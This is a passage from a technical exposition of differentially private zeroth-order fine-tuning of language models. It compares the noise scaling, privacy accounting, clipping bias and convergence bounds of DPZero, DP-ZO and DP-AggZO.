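5. Multiply the noisy average by u, and subtract α times the result from x.

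In the three-dimensional example with u = (1, 1, −1) and a directional difference of 1, adding noise z = 0.4 to the difference would change the estimate from (1, 1, −1) to (1.4, 1.4, −1.4). Isotropic noise would move the three coordinates independently, so the result would no longer lie along u.

Suppose DPGD-0th clips vectors at Ld and DPZero clips numbers at L√d, so that clipping has the same effect on every example in both methods. DPZero's σ is then smaller by a factor of √d. Multiplying z by u, which has length √d, cancels this reduction, so both methods add equally strong noise along u. DPGD-0th also adds noise of the same strength in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to u, where the estimate is always zero and so reveals nothing about the data. DPZero omits this extra noise, which divides the expected squared length of the noise by d and reduces p from 3 to 2.

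| Method | Threshold | Squared noise length grows as | p | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent | L | d · L² | 1 | √d/(nε) |
| DPGD-0th | Ld | d · (Ld)² | 3 | d√d/(nε) |
| Scalar noise, worst-case threshold | L√d | d · (L√d)² | 2 | d/(nε) |

Scalar noise alone therefore improves the bound by a factor of √d. For RoBERTa-large, with the same constants, the number of examples needed for the bound to be informative falls from about 370 trillion to about 20 billion, which is still impractical. The remaining gap to gradient descent comes from the threshold L√d, and DPZero's convergence proof closes most of that gap by using a smaller threshold.

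Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZero*, describe scalar noise as the common feature of differentially private zeroth-order methods and call its scale independent of dimension. The scale of the number z is independent of d when C is, but the noise in the update, z·u, has a typical length of σ√d, the same as isotropic noise with standard deviation σ. Averaged over u, the two kinds of noise also have the same covariance, σ²I. Tang and colleagues expected noise in a single dimension to hurt accuracy less than noise on a whole gradient. The calculation supports this for a comparison with DPGD-0th, but it does not show an advantage for scalar noise over DP-SGD at the same σ.

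Tang and colleagues' algorithm, DP-ZO, differs from DPZero in some details. It draws Gaussian directions, though they also found that this makes almost no difference. It uses random batches that include each example independently with probability B/n, and it divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size B, not the actual one. DP-ZO clips the difference between the two losses before dividing by 2λ, so thresholds in the two papers have different units. With λ = 0.001, a threshold of 0.05 on the loss difference corresponds to 25 on the directional difference.

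### Why the updates are private

The privacy proof assumes an observer who knows the starting model, the algorithm and every direction u. At each step, this observer learns only the noisy average about the data, because everything else in the update is already known. Replacing one example changes the clipped average by at most 2C/n, so Gaussian noise makes its release private. The composition rule covers all T releases, even though each one depends on the model produced by the earlier ones. Computing the next model from the noisy average and u is post-processing, which uses no further data and cannot weaken the guarantee.

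The guarantee therefore covers every intermediate model as well as the final one. It also covers the compact training record that zeroth-order methods allow, which consists of one seed and one noisy number per step. A program that publishes this record must draw the privacy noise from a separate, secret source of randomness. If the published seed also generated the noise z, anyone could reproduce z and subtract it.

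Zhang and colleagues stress that the proof does not use the randomness of u. It holds for any direction, even a fixed one, provided that the direction is chosen without depending on the private data. An algorithm that tried several directions and kept the one that reduced the private loss most would break this condition, unless it counted that selection against the privacy budget. Directions based on public data satisfy the condition, as do directions based on the current parameters, which contain information about the private data only through earlier noisy releases. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict u to a subset of the parameters, which they choose by scoring the parameters without any private examples. They prove that the restricted method has the same privacy guarantee as the full one.

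The proof assumes that an observer sees u and every step, so it may overstate the privacy loss when the observer sees less. *Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (Wang and Tang, 2026) studies whether the random directions can provide privacy without added noise. Hidden-state analysis covers the case where only the final model is released.

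### How much noise one number needs

Take a dataset of 1,000 examples, 10,000 steps, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which are typical of experiments with these methods. The logarithm log(e + ε/δ) is about 12.2, and the formula gives

σ = 4C √(2 · 10,000 · 12.2) / (1,000 · 2) ≈ 0.99C

The noise is this large at every step, whatever the size of the model. The average of the clipped differences cannot exceed C, so the noise is about as large as the strongest possible signal. If the true average were 0.1C, the noisy number would have the wrong sign on 46% of steps and move the model the wrong way along u. Training can still succeed because the errors have random signs and largely cancel over thousands of steps, while the signal accumulates. Ten times as many examples would reduce σ to about 0.1C.

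The formula is convenient for proofs but adds more noise than necessary. For a single Gaussian release with sensitivity Δ, Tang and colleagues give the exact condition

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. T Gaussian releases lose exactly as much privacy as one release with sensitivity Δ√T. Solving the condition numerically for the example gives σ ≈ 0.40C, less than half of what the formula prescribes.

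Zhang and colleagues proved their theorems for steps that use the whole dataset but trained on batches of 64, and Tang and colleagues used batches of 16. With batches, the noise calculation can use amplification by subsampling. For 1,000 examples, batches of 16, 10,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Tang and colleagues added noise of 6.08C to the sum over the batch, or 0.38C after division by 16. Under the same definition of neighbouring datasets, steps that used all 1,000 examples would have needed 0.37C. The smaller batches therefore barely increase the privacy noise and require about 62 times fewer loss evaluations, although each one estimates the average loss less precisely. When Tang and colleagues increased the number of steps to 75,000, the noise on the sum rose 2.7-fold to 16.4C, close to the square root of the 7.5-fold increase in steps.

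These figures come from a numerical accountant, a program that computes the combined distribution of the privacy loss over all the steps. With subsampling, under the add-or-remove definition, adding an example and removing one give different privacy-loss distributions. Neither is always worse, so a correct accountant must calculate both and take the larger result. Tang and colleagues note that the Microsoft library they used calculates only one. They checked their settings for Gaussian noise with a Google library that calculates both, and found that none exceeded the intended ε.

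Replace-one also requires twice as much noise as add-or-remove, because the sum of clipped numbers has sensitivity 2C under replace-one and C under add-or-remove. Zhang and colleagues state DPZero's guarantee for replace-one. Tang and colleagues say that DPZero adds twice the necessary noise, which is true under add-or-remove, the definition they use. Under that definition, σ in the first example would fall from 0.99C to 0.49C. Comparing the two papers' accuracies at the same ε therefore slightly favours DP-ZO.

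At very small ε the noise can overwhelm training. When Ertan and colleagues used DPZero to fine-tune OPT-1.3B on 1,000 examples of SST-2, the model's accuracy stayed at or near chance for every ε below 1. They used the learning rate, threshold and sampling rate of a different method, so better tuning might have helped. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger OPT-13B with LoRA at ε = 0.5 and reached an F1 of 80.1 on the question-answering task SQuAD, compared with 46.2 without fine-tuning. F1 measures the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer.

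### Several directions per step

A step that averages K directions releases K numbers computed from the data. One example can change each number by up to Δ, so it can change the whole list by up to Δ√K in Euclidean distance. To keep the same privacy guarantee, the standard deviation of the noise on each number must be √K times as large, which raises the variance from σ² to Kσ².

This cancels the benefit of averaging the noise. The noise in the update is (1/K) Σₖ zₖuₖ, and because the zₖ are independent, its expected squared length is

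(1/K²) · K · Kσ² · d = dσ²

which is the same as for one direction. Averaging still makes the gradient estimate itself more accurate, and this allows larger steps and fewer of them. But in the bound above, the privacy error depends only on αT. Taking K times fewer steps, each K times longer, leaves it unchanged when K is far below d, and it requires the same number of loss evaluations. Early experiments by Tang and colleagues agree with this: several directions gave no improvement over one, and they used K = 1 for the rest of their work.

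Looser privacy accounting can make extra directions look harmful. Liu and colleagues divide the privacy budget equally among K directions, so in their theorem the variance of the noise on each number grows as K², up to a logarithmic factor. With 16 directions, the noise has 16 times the standard deviation it would have with one, whereas composition needs only 4 times. This accounting makes the noise term in their error bound grow in proportion to K.

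DP-AggZO, a method by Bao and colleagues, gains from using more directions by collecting the K directional differences of one example into a vector and clipping the whole vector to length at most C. One example can then change the sum of these vectors by at most C in length, whatever K is, but the typical length of the vector grows as √K, so C usually has to grow with it. However, the length of a vector with many random entries varies much less, relative to its size, than a single entry does, so C needs less margin for directions that happen to give large differences.

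Ertan and colleagues compare DP-AggZO using 16 directions with DPZero using one, both at ε = 2. Each step of DP-AggZO therefore takes 16 times as many loss evaluations per example. On OPT-6.7B, the extra directions raised SST-2 accuracy from 92.7% to 93.8% and SQuAD F1 from 78.5 to 82.9. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.8%, but SQuAD F1 fell from 88.4 to 88.0. The Llama figures come from single runs, so the evidence for using extra directions comes mainly from OPT-6.7B.

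### Laplace noise and pure privacy

Gaussian noise always requires a small δ, because the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets grows without limit in the tails of the noise. The δ covers those rare outputs. Pure ε-differential privacy, the stronger guarantee with δ = 0, requires the ratio to be bounded for every output.

The Laplace mechanism provides pure ε-privacy by adding noise with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. Shifting this density by Δ changes it at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), so setting b = Δ/ε is enough. When each coordinate of a vector gets independent Laplace noise, these factors multiply, so the scale must match the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates. For d coordinates, that sum can be √d times the Euclidean length of the change. With a million trained parameters, this difference alone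 could require DP-SGD to use noise 1,000 times larger on each coordinate. A zeroth-order method avoids this penalty because it adds noise to a single number, for which the absolute change and the Euclidean length are the same.

The number of steps becomes more expensive, however. Pure privacy losses add up, so ε grows with T and not with √T. If each step includes an example with probability q and adds Laplace noise of scale sC to the sum, Tang and colleagues prove that the total is

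ε = T · log(1 + q(e^(1/s) − 1))

For batches of 20 from 1,000 examples, 2,000 steps and s = 10.5, this gives ε = 4. The main Gaussian experiments ran for 75,000 steps with batches of 16, and at ε = 4 needed noise with a standard deviation of 4.8C. Under pure privacy, the same schedule would require a Laplace scale of about 300C, which explains why the Laplace runs were much shorter.

Tang and colleagues tested pure privacy by fine-tuning OPT-13B with LoRA on 1,000 SQuAD examples. DP-ZO with Laplace noise reached an F1 of 73.5 at ε = 4 and 78.8 at ε = 15. DP-SGD with Laplace noise stayed at 47.3 for ε between 4 and 15, barely above the 46.2 the model scored without fine-tuning. Even at ε = 10,450, which gives no meaningful protection, it remained behind DP-ZO. Tang and colleagues call DP-ZO the first method to give useful accuracy for large language models under pure privacy at a budget like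 ε = 4. The evidence covers only one model and one task, but the gap is large and the theory explains it.

More data narrowed the gap between private and non-private zeroth-order training. With 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, the private score at ε = 4 rose from 73.5 to 79.9, while the non-private score stayed at about 86.9.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from insisting on δ = 0 and not from the shape of the Laplace distribution. With δ = 10⁻⁵, both kinds of noise work well on the same task:

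| Noise | F1 at ε = 0.5 | F1 at ε = 1 | F1 at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Laplace, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 77.6 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Laplace, δ = 0 | not reported | not reported | 73.5 |

Gaussian noise is still the better choice when a small δ is acceptable. At ε = 1, the accountants gave almost the same scale for both distributions, 16.4C for the Gaussian and 16.3C for the Laplace. But the standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so the noise in each number was about 40% larger than with the Gaussian.

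## Clipping the loss difference

The noise in a private zeroth-order method is proportional to the clipping threshold, so even with scalar noise, the worst-case threshold L√d gives √d times the error of noisy gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues reduced this factor to a logarithmic one by choosing a threshold that directional differences almost never reach. The thresholds that work best in experiments are far lower relative to the gradients, so they clip many examples, which changes what the model learns.

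### Typical and worst-case differences

When λ is very small, an example's directional difference is D = u·∇f. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the gradient has length at most L, and D reaches L√d only when the gradient has length L and u points exactly along it. The average of D² over u is ‖∇f‖², so D is typically no larger than about L in any dimension.

A tail bound makes this precise. For u uniform on the sphere of radius √d, Zhang and colleagues show that

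P(|u·∇f| ≥ C) ≤ 2√(2π) exp(−C²/(8L²))

The proof uses a known fact about the unit sphere. If a function's values at any two points on the sphere differ by at most the angle between them, its value at a random point differs from its mean by γ or more with probability at most 2√(2π) exp(−dγ²/8). A unit vector's component along the gradient is such a function, with mean zero. Since u has length √d, |u·∇f| ≥ C exactly when the absolute value of this component is at least γ = C/(√d‖∇f‖). Substituting this γ into the bound cancels d and gives an exponent of −C²/(8‖∇f‖²), which is at most −C²/(8L²) because ‖∇f‖ ≤ L.

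At C = 10L, the tail bound on the probability is about 0.00002. For a model with 355 million parameters, the worst case is 18,800L. The tail bound is loose, because in high dimensions u·∇f is nearly normal with a standard deviation of at most L. A normal variable falls more than ten standard deviations from its mean with a probability of about 10⁻²³, and a threshold of 4.3L would be enough for a probability of 0.00002.

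If C is a fixed multiple of L, the squared length of the noise grows as dL² instead of d²L². The exponent p therefore falls from 2 to 1, and the error falls to order √d/(nε), the same as for noisy gradient descent.

A run that trains for 10,000 steps and uses all 1,000 examples at each step involves 10 million directional differences, and the bound must cover all of them. Multiplying the tail bound by 10 million shows that the probability of clipping any of them is below 1% when C = 13.4L.

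A positive λ can add up to ℓλd/2 to the size of a directional difference, so the theory also requires λ to shrink at least as fast as 1/d. With 355 million parameters and the usual λ = 10⁻³, this upper bound is 177,500ℓ. The bound assumes that the loss has curvature ℓ along u, which is very unlikely for a random direction if the loss curves strongly in only a few directions.

### Why the proof must control rare clipping

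Whether a step is clipped depends on u, so the directions on unclipped steps are not exactly uniform, and the average of uuᵀ over them is not exactly the identity. Zhang and colleagues start from the known average over all directions and subtract the most that the directions causing clipping could have contributed. The product of the gradient and its estimate can be as large as L²d, so the correction can be as large as L²d times the probability of clipping.

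With 355 million parameters and C = 10L, the tail bound for a single example would allow a correction of about 6,600L². This would make the theorem useless, because the squared gradient norm is never more than L². The probability of clipping has to be well below 1/d. Since the tail bound shrinks exponentially in C², it is enough for C to grow with the square root of log d. The proof uses

C = 4L √(log M)

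where M = 2√(2π) n³ε²(r + 2)(d + 8ℓB(r + 2)/L²) / (r log(e + ε/δ)). Here r is the effective rank and B is an upper limit on the size of the average loss during training, which the theorem assumes. For n = 1,000, ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 355 million parameters, and leaving out the term with B, the threshold is about 25.6L. A model ten times larger would need 26.3L.

| Clipped quantity | Threshold | Value for 355 million parameters | p |
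|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Du, with isotropic noise | Ld | 355,000,000L | 3 |
| Number D, worst case | L√d | 18,800L | 2 |
| Number D, with high probability | 4L√(log M) | 26L | 1, with a logarithmic factor |

This argument also explains why the proof draws u from a sphere. Every direction then has length √d, which limits the damage a clipped step can do. Gaussian directions have no maximum length, but Zhang and colleagues expect the result to hold for them too and leave the proof for future work.

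Under the same assumptions, the smaller threshold reduces the number of examples needed for an informative bound from about 20 billion to tens of millions. That is still far more than most fine-tuning datasets contain.

### How clipping biases the average

The safe threshold depends on L, an upper bound on the size of every example's gradient at every point. Nobody knows this number for a language model, so practitioners choose C by trial. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 50 to 400 on RoBERTa-large. On a smaller RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters, they found that high thresholds added unnecessary noise while low ones biased the training.

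To see how the bias arises, suppose three examples have gradients along the same line, with components 1, 2 and −9, so that the average is −2. If u has component 1 along this line, the directional differences are also 1, 2 and −9. With C = 4, clipping changes them to 1, 2 and −4, and the average shrinks to −1/3. With C = 2, they become 1, 2 and −2, and the average is +1/3, so the model would move the wrong way even without privacy noise.

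Other directions do not cancel this bias. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, calculated the average effect of clipping over Gaussian directions as λ goes to 0. On average, an example with gradient ∇f contributes

(2Φ(C/‖∇f‖) − 1) ∇f

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The factor in front is the probability that |u·∇f| is below C. Clipping therefore preserves the average direction of each example's contribution and shortens it, and it shortens long gradients more than short ones.

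| Threshold C | Average clipped difference in the example | Average estimate over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | −2 | −1.20 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.25 |

Clipping biases the average gradient because gradient lengths differ between examples. If they were all the same, clipping would only shorten the average, and a larger step size could make up for it. When C is far below every gradient's length, the factor is about 0.80 C/‖∇f‖, so every example contributes equally, regardless of its gradient's length.

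### Clipping measured during fine-tuning

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Differentially Private Zeroth-order Optimization for Fine-tuning LLMs*, measured the size of directional differences. They took a RoBERTa-large model midway through DPZero training on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and computed differences along 512 random directions. The distribution had a heavy tail. Many values were above 200, one of the thresholds that earlier work had recommended, and the histogram extends to 1,000.

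Individual gradients can be very long. In an experiment by Gollapudi and colleagues with 10% of the training labels deliberately changed, one example had an average directional difference of 672. If the differences are normally distributed, this corresponds to a gradient of length about 840. A threshold of 26L would then have to be at least 22,000, and the noise would be over 100 times larger than with C = 200. Keeping the noise acceptable therefore requires a threshold low enough that clipping is frequent.

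Bao and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption that clipping is rare with an explicit error term. If S is the sum of a batch's directional differences and S′ is the sum after clipping, the relative clipping error is e = (S − S′)/S. In the three-example calculation with C = 2, S = −6 and S′ = 1, so e = 7/6. Clipping reverses the step whenever e is above 1, as it is here.

Their bound on the expected change in the loss after one step has three terms. The first is a decrease of α(1 − E[e])‖∇F‖², so clipping error directly reduces progress. The second raises the bound when the mean squared clipping error or the individual gradients are large. The third is (ℓα²/2)rC²(1 + m²), where C is the clipping threshold and m is the noise multiplier. Raising C reduces the clipping error but increases the third term. The bound overstates the noise, because dividing the batch sum by B should reduce m²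 to m²/B², but the trade-off remains.

### How DP-AggZO clips several directions together

For a single example, Bao and colleagues show that the clipping error is at most E[D²]/C² when C² is larger than E[D²]. Along one random direction, D may be close to zero or several times its typical size, so no single threshold suits every draw. DP-AggZO reduces this variation by measuring each example's loss difference along K directions before clipping. One step of DP-AggZO runs as follows.

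1. Draw a random batch, including each example independently with probability q.
2. Draw K independent Gaussian directions u₁, …, u_K. For each one, compute the losses of every example in the batch at x + λuₖ and x − λuₖ.
3. For each example, form the vector (D₁, …, D_K)/K from its directional differences.
4. If the vector is longer than C, scale it down to length C.
5. Add up the clipped vectors over the batch, and add independent noise from N(0, m²C²) to each of the K entries.
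6. Multiply the k-th noisy entry by uₖ, add up the K results, divide by the target batch size, and subtract α times the result from x.

The target batch size is q times the number of examples. Under the add-or-remove definition of privacy, the number of examples is private, so the algorithm first adds Laplace noise to it. This step used 5% of the privacy budget in the experiments.

The noise does not cancel the gain, because clipping the whole vector limits one example's influence to C for any K. If an example's gradient has length s, its vector has a typical length of s/√K, so C can shrink in proportion: C = β/√K for a fixed β. The noise in the update then has expected squared length

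K · m²C² · d = m²β²d

before division by the batch size, which is the same as for DPZero with threshold β and the same m.

For large K, the length of an example's vector hardly varies, so clipping in DP-AggZO multiplies the example's contribution by almost exactly min(1, β/s). DPZero's average factor is 2Φ(β/s) − 1, which is always smaller. When s = β, the factors are 1 and 0.68, and when s is far above β, DP-AggZO retains about 25% more of the gradient. Using more directions removes the random part of the clipping error, but clipping still shortens long gradients more than short ones, which biases the average. In the three-example calculation with a threshold of 2, the contributions would be 1, 2 and −2, so the average would still have the wrong sign.

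DP-SGD applies the same factor, min(1, β/s), when it clips gradients at β. As K grows, the expected update of DP-AggZO therefore approaches that of DP-SGD. This theory explains an advantage of DP-AggZO over DPZero, but not over first-order training.

Bao and colleagues measured relative clipping error over the first 200 steps and found that it sometimes reached about 6 with DPZero, which uses one direction, but stayed below 1 with 16 or 256 directions. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using more directions. With one direction, the sum in the denominator of e is often close to zero, so a large relative error may come from a step that would have been tiny even without clipping. The denominator is rarely so small with many directions, where it is the length of a vector.

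### Accuracy and cost of DP-AggZO

Bao and colleagues compared DP-AggZO with DPZero and with DP-AdamW, which is DP-SGD with the AdamW optimiser. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 512 examples per class for most tasks. The test accuracies, in per cent, at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ were as follows:

| Task | DPZero | DP-AggZO, K = 64 | DP-AggZO, K = 256 | DP-AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
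| SST-5 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| SNLI | 73.6 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MNLI | 62.7 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| RTE | 70.4 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 72.8 |
| TREC | 83.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

DP-AggZO's gains over DPZero are largest on MNLI and TREC and small on SST-2, which has only two classes. At ε = 6, DP-AggZO with 256 directions reached 78.2% on MNLI. Liu and colleagues' method, which trains only a subset of the parameters, reached 74.8% under the looser guarantee of ε = 8. At ε = 0.5, DP-AggZO reached 91.2% on TREC, compared with 73.8% for DPZero and 77.6% for DP-AdamW.

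However, the comparison with DPZero is not quite fair. Across both values of ε, 11 of the 12 DPZero accuracies are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had reported, who trained for 10,000 steps with a fixed step size and tuned only the threshold. With the same number of steps, even non-private training reached only 69.2% on MNLI, while Bao and colleagues' longer non-private runs reached 79.8%. Some of the 12-point gain on MNLI therefore probably comes from better training settings.

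The experiments on OPT-1.3B give cleaner evidence, because Bao and colleagues searched over the settings of all three methods. At ε = 2, the F1 score on SQuAD was 72.3 with DPZero, 76.3 with DP-AggZO using 16 directions, 78.3 with DP-AggZO using 64, and 78.0 with DP-AdamW. Accuracy on SST-2 was 86.6% with DPZero, 91.2% with DP-AggZO using 64 directions, and 91.0% with DP-AdamW. Most results come from one random seed, and Bao and colleagues put the standard deviation between seeds at around one percentage point. On this model, DP-AggZO is clearly better than DPZero and about as good as DP-AdamW.

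DP-AggZO evaluates the directions one after another, so it needs no more memory than DPZero. On OPT-1.3B with SST-2, both used 4.13 GiB, while DP-AdamW used 31.25 GiB. But each DP-AggZO step takes 2K forward passes per example (128 for K = 64 and 512 for K = 256), compared with two for DPZero.

Taking fewer steps offsets part of this extra computation. Bao and colleagues estimate that K = 64 takes only two to three times as much computation as DPZero, because it converges in a few hundred steps. Their experiments allowed 1,000 steps. At the same batch size, 1,000 steps with K = 64 take 6.4 times as many forward passes as 10,000 steps of DPZero, and 1,000 steps with K = 256 take 25.6 times as many. K = 64 gives most of the benefit, and accuracy on MNLI improved little beyond that.

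### Why clipping helps without privacy

Clipping can improve zeroth-order training even without privacy noise. Zhang and colleagues found that MeZO failed to converge at a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ without clipping, while clipping allowed larger steps and gave better results. In a later talk, Oh listed why clipping helps as an open question. Clipping the average gradient was already known to help in some cases, but this method clips each example's loss difference separately.

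Gollapudi and colleagues tested this by removing the noise from DPZero and varying the threshold and step size on four tasks. On SNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, clipping raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 80.9% to between 82.6% and 83.0%, averaged over five seeds. The best step size was inversely proportional to the threshold, and αC was 0.0005 over a wide range. This fits the calculation above, in which the average update is proportional to C when most differences exceed C.

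Bao and colleagues' private results follow the same pattern. On SQuAD with K = 64, the best step sizes for thresholds of 3.75, 7.5 and 15 were 4 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵, so the product αC stayed at 0.00015. Lowering C therefore eventually stops helping private training. Once clipping affects nearly every difference, a lower threshold shrinks the signal and the noise equally, and the larger step size scales both back up.

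With C = 10, the SNLI model was more accurate than the one trained without clipping, but its loss was higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.45. It was also overconfident, with an average gap of 13.7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 2.1 without clipping.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the reduced influence of mislabelled and ambiguous examples, which tend to have large gradients. In one such example, the first sentence describes an excavator digging in cement, the second mentions a child, and the pair is wrongly labelled as if the second followed from the first. The algorithm clipped this example 389 times in a run expected to draw it about 417 times.

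Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels, and the clipped model reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the unclipped one. The advantage disappeared when half the labels were wrong. In the second, they trained without clipping, removed the 10% of examples with the highest loss, and trained again from the start, which raised accuracy almost to the level of clipping. Ambiguous examples normally penalise overconfidence, so limiting their influence would also explain the poor calibration.

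Reweighting is probably not the whole explanation. It should help first-order training equally, but clipping each example in first-order training raised accuracy on SNLI only from 87.8% to 88.2%. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that in zeroth-order training, clipping also limits the variance from the random direction, which allows much larger steps.

These findings are compatible with Bao and colleagues' analysis of the loss. Clipping makes the loss worse, but on these tasks accuracy can improve at the same time. DP-AggZO also removes much of the random clipping error but keeps the reweighting that reduces the influence of mislabelled examples.

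### Adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold may not suit a whole run. In Gollapudi and colleagues' experiments, clipping affected the vast majority of differences in the first 4,000 of 10,000 steps and fewer later. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes DP-SGD methods that change the threshold during training by lowering it on a schedule, following a quantile of the gradient lengths, or setting it from public data.

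These rules could also apply to a single number, although a quantile estimated from private data would use part of the privacy budget. AdaClip, which *DP-MacAdam* (2026) builds on, is harder to transfer. It subtracts a running estimate of the mean gradient and rescales each coordinate before clipping, so less noise goes to coordinates that vary little. A directional difference has only one coordinate. Its sign also depends on a fresh random direction at each step, so the average of past differences does not help predict the next one.

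Adapting the threshold to each batch may remove the benefit of clipping. Gollapudi and colleagues tested a non-private rule that replaces the most extreme differences in a batch with the nearest remaining values. Its best accuracy on SNLI was 81.1%, about the same as without clipping. This rule limits outliers relative to the rest of the batch, whereas a low fixed threshold makes the contributions of most examples nearly equal. When clipping affects nearly every difference, changing the threshold over time has much the same effect as changing the step size, which requires no private data.

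## Convergence bounds for smooth losses and the role of effective rank

DPZero's error bound still contains √d because the smoothness assumption allows the loss to have curvature as large as ℓ in every direction. Noise has little effect in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so Zhang and colleagues describe the total curvature by an effective rank r and prove that √r can replace √d.

### The definition

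The Hessian ∇²F(x), the d × d matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves at x. Along a unit vector w, the curvature is wᵀ∇²F(x)w. Zhang and colleagues assume that one fixed matrix H limits the curvature everywhere:

−H ⪯ ∇²F(x) ⪯ H for every x

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds along every direction w. The matrix H has no negative eigenvalues and satisfies

‖H‖ ≤ ℓ and Tr(H) ≤ r‖H‖

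where ‖H‖ is its largest eigenvalue and the trace, Tr(H), is the sum of all its eigenvalues. The assumption also requires each example's loss to be L-Lipschitz and ℓ-smooth, and the average loss to have a finite minimum. With r = d it adds almost nothing to ordinary smoothness, because H = ℓI then works for any twice-differentiable ℓ-smooth loss.

Effective rank can be far smaller than ordinary rank. Suppose that the i-th eigenvalue of H is ℓ/i. No eigenvalue is zero, so H has full rank d, but

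r = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d ≈ ln d + 0.58

For a model with 355 million parameters, r is about 20, and it would be only 2.3 higher for a model ten times larger. This value depends heavily on how fast the eigenvalues shrink. If they fall as ℓ/i², r stays below 1.65 in any dimension, but if they fall as ℓ/√i, r is about 2√d, or 37,700 for the same model.

### Weighting a step by curvature

A second-order expansion bounds the loss after any step s:

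F(x + s) ≤ F(x) + ∇F(x)·s + ½ sᵀHs

The squared H-norm of the step s is sᵀHs, written ‖s‖²_H. It weights each component of the step by the curvature in that direction. Smoothness alone would give ℓ‖s‖² instead, which treats every direction as if it had the maximum curvature.

DPZero moves along u, and the expected value of uᵀHu is Tr(H) because E[uuᵀ] = I. The noise z·u therefore has an expected squared H-norm of σ²Tr(H), which is at most ℓrσ². Without the low-rank assumption, the bound would be ℓdσ².

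The gradient estimate needs more care. The estimate is longest when u has a large component along the gradient, and the loss might curve most strongly in that same direction. For u on the sphere of radius √d, as λ goes to 0, the average is

E[(u·∇F)² uᵀHu] = (d/(d + 2)) · (2∇FᵀH∇F + ‖∇F‖² Tr(H))

which is at most ℓ(r + 2)‖∇F‖². When H is the identity, the formula gives d‖∇F‖², the expected squared length of the estimate. The step size can therefore rise from 1/(4ℓd) to 1/(4ℓ(r + 2)).

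### The guarantees for DPGD-0th and DPZero

Low effective rank alone does not rescue DPGD-0th, which clips whole vectors at C = Ld and adds isotropic noise. Under the assumption above, Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues gives, at a randomly chosen step,

E‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ 16 (ℓ(F(x₀) − F*) + 2L²) · d√(r log(e + ε/δ)) / (nε)

One factor of √d has become √r, but the factor d from the clipping threshold remains. For RoBERTa-large with r = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this bound would be informative only with more than about 89 billion examples.

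Theorem 3 covers DPZero with the threshold C = 4L√(log M) from the analysis of rare clipping. It assumes in addition that |F| never exceeds some number B during training, and that λ is very small. The bound is

E‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ (64 (ℓ(F(x₀) − F*) + L² log M) + 2L²) · √(r log(e + ε/δ)) / (nε)

The dimension now appears only inside log M. If r were 20, replacing √d by √r would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 4,200, from tens of millions to several thousand. The theorem's looser constants give about 25,000, even without the term for the initial loss. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 512 examples per class, so the bound is uninformative for a two-class task even with this favourable value of r.

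The looser constants arise because the theorem's number of steps does not take the larger clipping threshold into account. Choosing the number of steps to balance the error terms in the proof gives

32C √(Tr(H) (F(x₀) − F*) log(e + ε/δ)) / (nε)

In this form, the bound depends on curvature only through Tr(H). The effective rank r is Tr(H) divided by the curvature in the sharpest direction, so a loss with a large r can still be easy to train if that curvature is small.

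### How the proof of Theorem 3 works

1. Apply the second-order expansion to one step. The noise z has mean zero, so on average it affects only the curvature term, where it adds (α²/2)σ²uᵀHu.
2. Consider only the event that the step clips no example. The clipped estimate then equals the ordinary one. The curvature terms cannot be negative, so leaving out the other outcomes raises their average by at most a factor of one over the probability of no clipping. The two averages in the H-norm then limit them.
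3. Bound the progress along the gradient from below. It is at least ‖∇F‖²/2, minus a correction for the bias from λ and a correction of L²d times the probability of clipping.
4. Set α = 1/(4ℓ(r + 2)), so that the curvature term of the estimate cancels at most half of this progress. Rearranging shows that ‖∇F‖² is, on average, at most 4/α times the expected decrease in the loss, plus 2ℓαrσ² + ℓ²d³λ² + 4L²d · P(clipping).
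5. Add up the T steps. The decreases collapse to F(x₀) − F(x_T) only if they all refer to the same event, so the proof switches from "no clipping at this step" to "no clipping in the whole run". The limit B on the loss controls the cost of this switch, which is at most 8B/α times the probability of any clipping.
6. Choose C large enough and λ small enough to make the corrections minor. Two main terms remain:

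4(F(x₀) − F*)/(αT) + 64ℓrC² · αT log(e + ε/δ)/(n²ε²)

The theorem uses T = n(r + 2)ε/(4√(r log(e + ε/δ))), which makes both terms of order √r/(nε), up to logarithmic factors and the constants of the loss.

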